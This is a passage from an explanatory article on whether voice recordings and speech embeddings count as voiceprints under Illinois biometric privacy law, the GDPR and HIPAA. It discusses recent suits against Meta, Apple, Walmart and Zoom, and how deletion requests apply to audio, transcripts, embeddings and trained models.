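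People can sue under the Illinois statute for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Illinois now treats repeated collection from one person by the same method as a single violation, but class actions can still involve very large sums. The statute exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial-privacy law, so it doesn't cover many banks that verify customers by voice.

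### Is it a voiceprint if nobody has used it?

Even speech software made for other purposes, such as transcription, computes numbers that can identify a speaker. Companies and plaintiffs disagree about whether these numbers, or the recordings behind them, count as voiceprints before anyone uses them to identify a speaker. The leading case is *Delgado v. Meta*, which a federal court in California is hearing under Illinois law.

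Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta in August 2023. She had dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Facebook or Messenger, and alleges that Meta collected her voiceprint without the required notice and release. Meta argued that a voiceprint is "something more" than a recording and that she had to show that Meta used it. Judge Susan Illston disagreed in February 2024, ruling that plaintiffs must allege that the collection made Meta "capable of determining their identities", as quoted by Courthouse News. Two claims survived, one about notice and consent and one about the missing destruction schedule.

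The parties then argued over what evidence Meta had to hand over. Meta objected to questions about technology that could turn recordings into other data that could identify someone. In *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Illston required Meta to answer questions about its capabilities in general, including technology it had not set up for Illinois users. She relied partly on *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. That court ruled for Meta because the "face signatures" Meta had computed from photographs could not identify anyone. But it accepted that the Illinois statute applies if a company could identify a person from a scan, even if it never does.

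In May 2026 Judge Illston denied Meta's request for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *The voiceprint you didn't mean to create* that Delgado had presented evidence of systems that could link recordings to users, including account records and probabilistic matching. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only if the user has formally enrolled by supplying a voice sample, but she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

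MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that Illston found a factual dispute over whether Meta could identify Delgado from her recordings. The ruling therefore does not establish that Meta made voiceprints. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that in July she refused Meta permission to appeal immediately, reasoning that *Zellmer* had already settled the legal standard. The case was still under way in late September.

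*Zaluda v. Apple* bears more directly on embeddings. The plaintiffs allege that the speech recogniser in Apple's assistant Siri computes "feature vectors" from everything users say and that these vectors can identify the speaker. On 29 January 2026, an Illinois state court let them sue as a class. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) puts the number of Siri users in Illinois during the period at 2.6 to 3.9 million. At one violation per user, damages could range from $2.6 billion to $19.5 billion. The court decided only that the claims were similar enough to try together, so a trial would still have to establish whether the vectors can identify speakers.

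Companies can reasonably argue from the wording that a voice recording is not in itself a voiceprint. Legislators listed "voiceprint" rather than voice recordings, and placed it beside fingerprints and retina scans, which people normally take to identify someone. If a recording counts as a voiceprint whenever software could extract one from it, every clear voicemail is a voiceprint and the distinction disappears. Relying on account records creates a similar problem, because an account number identifies the customer whether or not the voice does.

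Plaintiffs can point out that "used to identify" appears only in the definition of biometric information, not in the list of identifiers. The duty to obtain a release also applies before collection, when nobody can know how the company will use the data. People cannot change their voices if a thief or a new owner uses the vectors to recognise them.

The plaintiffs' argument is more convincing for embeddings than for recordings. An ECAPA-TDNN embedding can match its speaker to a new call, regardless of why the company computed it. The argument is less clear-cut for vectors from a speech recogniser, because Kuzmin and colleagues' attacker could recognise speakers only unreliably from a transcription encoder's vectors. The statute does not specify how accurate identification must be, so in a case like *Zaluda* much may depend on which speaker-recognition model an expert witness trains and how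 many candidate speakers it has to choose from.

Who holds the vectors also matters. In August 2026 another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their biometric data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Apple, however, failed to end a suit over the 128-number face vectors in its Photos app. A judge held on 30 September that data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's even if it is encrypted, Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. A company that stores encrypted voice embeddings on its own servers could face the same reasoning.

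### Why Meta won in California

Nicholas Robinson, a California resident, also accused Meta of taking a voiceprint from a Messenger call, but sued under a California anti-hacking law. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. Davis reports in *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* that the judge found Robinson had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms of service. Kimery (2026) notes in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* that the separate case under Illinois law continues.

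The two outcomes are compatible because an anti-hacking claim depends on whether the company had permission, which general terms of service can provide, while the Illinois statute requires a written notice and release specifically for biometric data. Robinson's defeat is therefore weak evidence of whether Meta's data would count as a voiceprint in Illinois.

An earlier California case failed for a different reason. In 2023 a federal court dismissed a claim that the brokerage Fidelity had examined the voiceprints of everyone who phoned, including people who had not enrolled in its voice verification system. Bloomberg Law's *Fidelity Escapes Class Action Over Caller Voiceprint ID System* (2023) reports that the plaintiffs relied on the state's Invasion of Privacy Act. The act's voiceprint section applies to examining voices to judge whether people are telling the truth, which Fidelity's system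 did not do.

### The suits against Walmart and Zoom

Two proposed class actions accuse Walmart of making voiceprints from customers' phone calls. Amber Smith filed the first in July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1622* (2026). Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas filed the second on 4 August in federal court in Illinois. They allege that an AI system measures each caller's pitch, cadence, tone and frequencies to create a mathematical template, and that it also tracks emotion.

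Callers hear that Walmart may record the call and their voice "for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The plaintiffs say this message does not meet the statute's requirements for written notice and release. TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026) reports that Walmart's privacy policy acknowledges collecting "biometric information such as voiceprints" when customers ask for help. The policy makes it harder for Walmart to argue that it only records calls, but does not prove that it made a voiceprint of any particular caller. The allegations were still untested when TechRepublic reported them in September.

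The suit against Zoom, filed in California on 25 September under the Illinois statute, concerns software that labels who said what in a meeting. The plaintiffs allege that Zoom's AI Companion tells participants apart by comparing numerical profiles of their voices, and that these profiles are voiceprints. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a test the plaintiffs say they ran on Scribe, a Zoom developer tool that reportedly uses the same technology. They gave it a meeting recording and short, unlabelled voice samples they had recorded separately. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right person's speech throughout the meeting.

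If the account is accurate, the profiles can link two recordings of the same person, which is not necessary for separating voices within one conversation. The account does not show that Zoom keeps the profiles afterwards. The complaint also cites a Zoom patent that describes storing voiceprints with user accounts, but companies patent many things they never build. There was no settlement at the end of September.

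In August, a California judge let claims about biometric voice data proceed against Otter.ai, another meeting-transcription company, but dismissed some other claims (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026).

### Voice prints in US health data

The federal health-privacy rules, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), cover health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. These organisations can share data much more freely once they have de-identified it by one of two permitted methods.

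The simpler way, known as safe harbor, is to remove 18 types of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, telephone numbers, record numbers, most dates, "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", and any other unique identifying characteristic. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

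A hospital might argue that an ordinary recording is not a voice print, but the last item on the list makes it risky to release an undisguised voice on that basis. The other way is for a qualified expert to determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. Tests of a disguised voice against well-informed attackers would be relevant evidence, especially if they included several recordings per patient.

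### One bleeped call under three sets of rules

Suppose a customer phones a company about a late refund. Software bleeps out the caller's name, address and account number. The company stores the audio under a ticket number, with a transcript and an embedding that the transcription software computed to tell the caller's voice from the employee's. The company later uses the call to train its speech recogniser.

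If the GDPR applies, the call is still personal data, because the ticket number can be linked to the customer and the voice can be matched to other calls. The employee's voice is personal data too. The company needs a legal basis for keeping the recording, must tell callers what it does with recordings, and must protect the files and delete them when it no longer needs them. It must also respond to requests for access or erasure. If it uses the embedding to recognise the caller, it also needs explicit consent or another Article 9 exception.

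Under the Illinois statute, removing the name makes little difference, because the duties depend on whether the company has a voiceprint. After the *Delgado* ruling, it is safest to treat the embedding as a voiceprint. The company would then need a written release before the software analyses the call, a published destruction schedule, and normally the caller's consent before sharing the embedding. Deleting the embedding a minute later would not excuse a missing release. It is unsettled whether the audio alone creates the same duties, and storing it with a link to the customer's account increases the risk.

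HIPAA does not apply to a shop's refund calls. If the caller had phoned a health insurer about a claim, the bleeped recording would remain protected health information, because it still contains the voice and probably dates. The insurer could use it to run its business but would have to secure it and have a suitable contract with any outside transcription company. The Illinois statute would probably not cover that call, because it excludes information collected for healthcare treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA.

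### What a deletion request should reach

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on or when the company no longer needs the data. Companies normally have a month to respond. They can refuse to erase data they need to meet a legal obligation or to deal with a legal claim. They must also pass the request on to anyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

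The Illinois statute has no equivalent request procedure, but its destruction deadline applies whether or not the person asks. HIPAA gives patients the right to see and correct their records, but no general right to have them deleted.

| What the company holds | GDPR erasure request | Illinois destruction deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, including copies held by contractors | Covered | Covered only if it counts as a voiceprint |
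| Transcript | Covered if the company can link it to the caller | Generally not covered |
| Embeddings | Covered if the company can link them to the caller | Probably covered if they can identify the caller |
| Trained model | Depends on whether someone could extract personal data from it | Unsettled |

Companies that delete voice recordings can easily overlook the transcripts. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had kept transcripts of children's requests to its assistant Alexa after parents asked the company to delete the recordings. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop improving its products with voice data that users have asked it to delete.

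Bleeping can make a request harder to fulfil, because a company that has also discarded the ticket numbers may be unable to tell which recordings belong to the person asking. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require the company to collect extra information just to identify the person, but the person can supply some, such as the date of a call or a voice sample. Searching the archive with that sample would be biometric identification, so the company would need the person's explicit consent.

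In its 2021 voice-assistant guidelines, the European Data Protection Board said that a company need not delete a model trained before a user withdrew consent, although it could not use that person's data for further training. The Board's 2024 opinion requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training set, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from their recordings is not anonymous. Regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the training data or even the model.

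American courts may soon have to consider models too. *When a voice becomes data* (Yelovets) reports that in May 2026 Illinois voice professionals filed nine related suits, alleging that companies had taken voiceprints from public recordings to develop AI systems. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), from the same month, names Voicebox and two other Meta speech systems. The allegations are unproven. Even if a court ordered a company to retrain such a model without the plaintiffs' recordings, the new model might still imitate their voices from a short sample, as Kim and colleagues' retrained VoiceBox did with the speakers it was meant to forget.

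A company that receives a deletion request should therefore remove the audio, transcript and embeddings, have its contractors do the same, and exclude the recordings from future training. It can do this only if it has tracked where each recording went. For models already in use, it should test what they reveal about the person and leave the recordings out of the next full retraining, since current unlearning methods often remove less of the recordings' influence than retraining without them.
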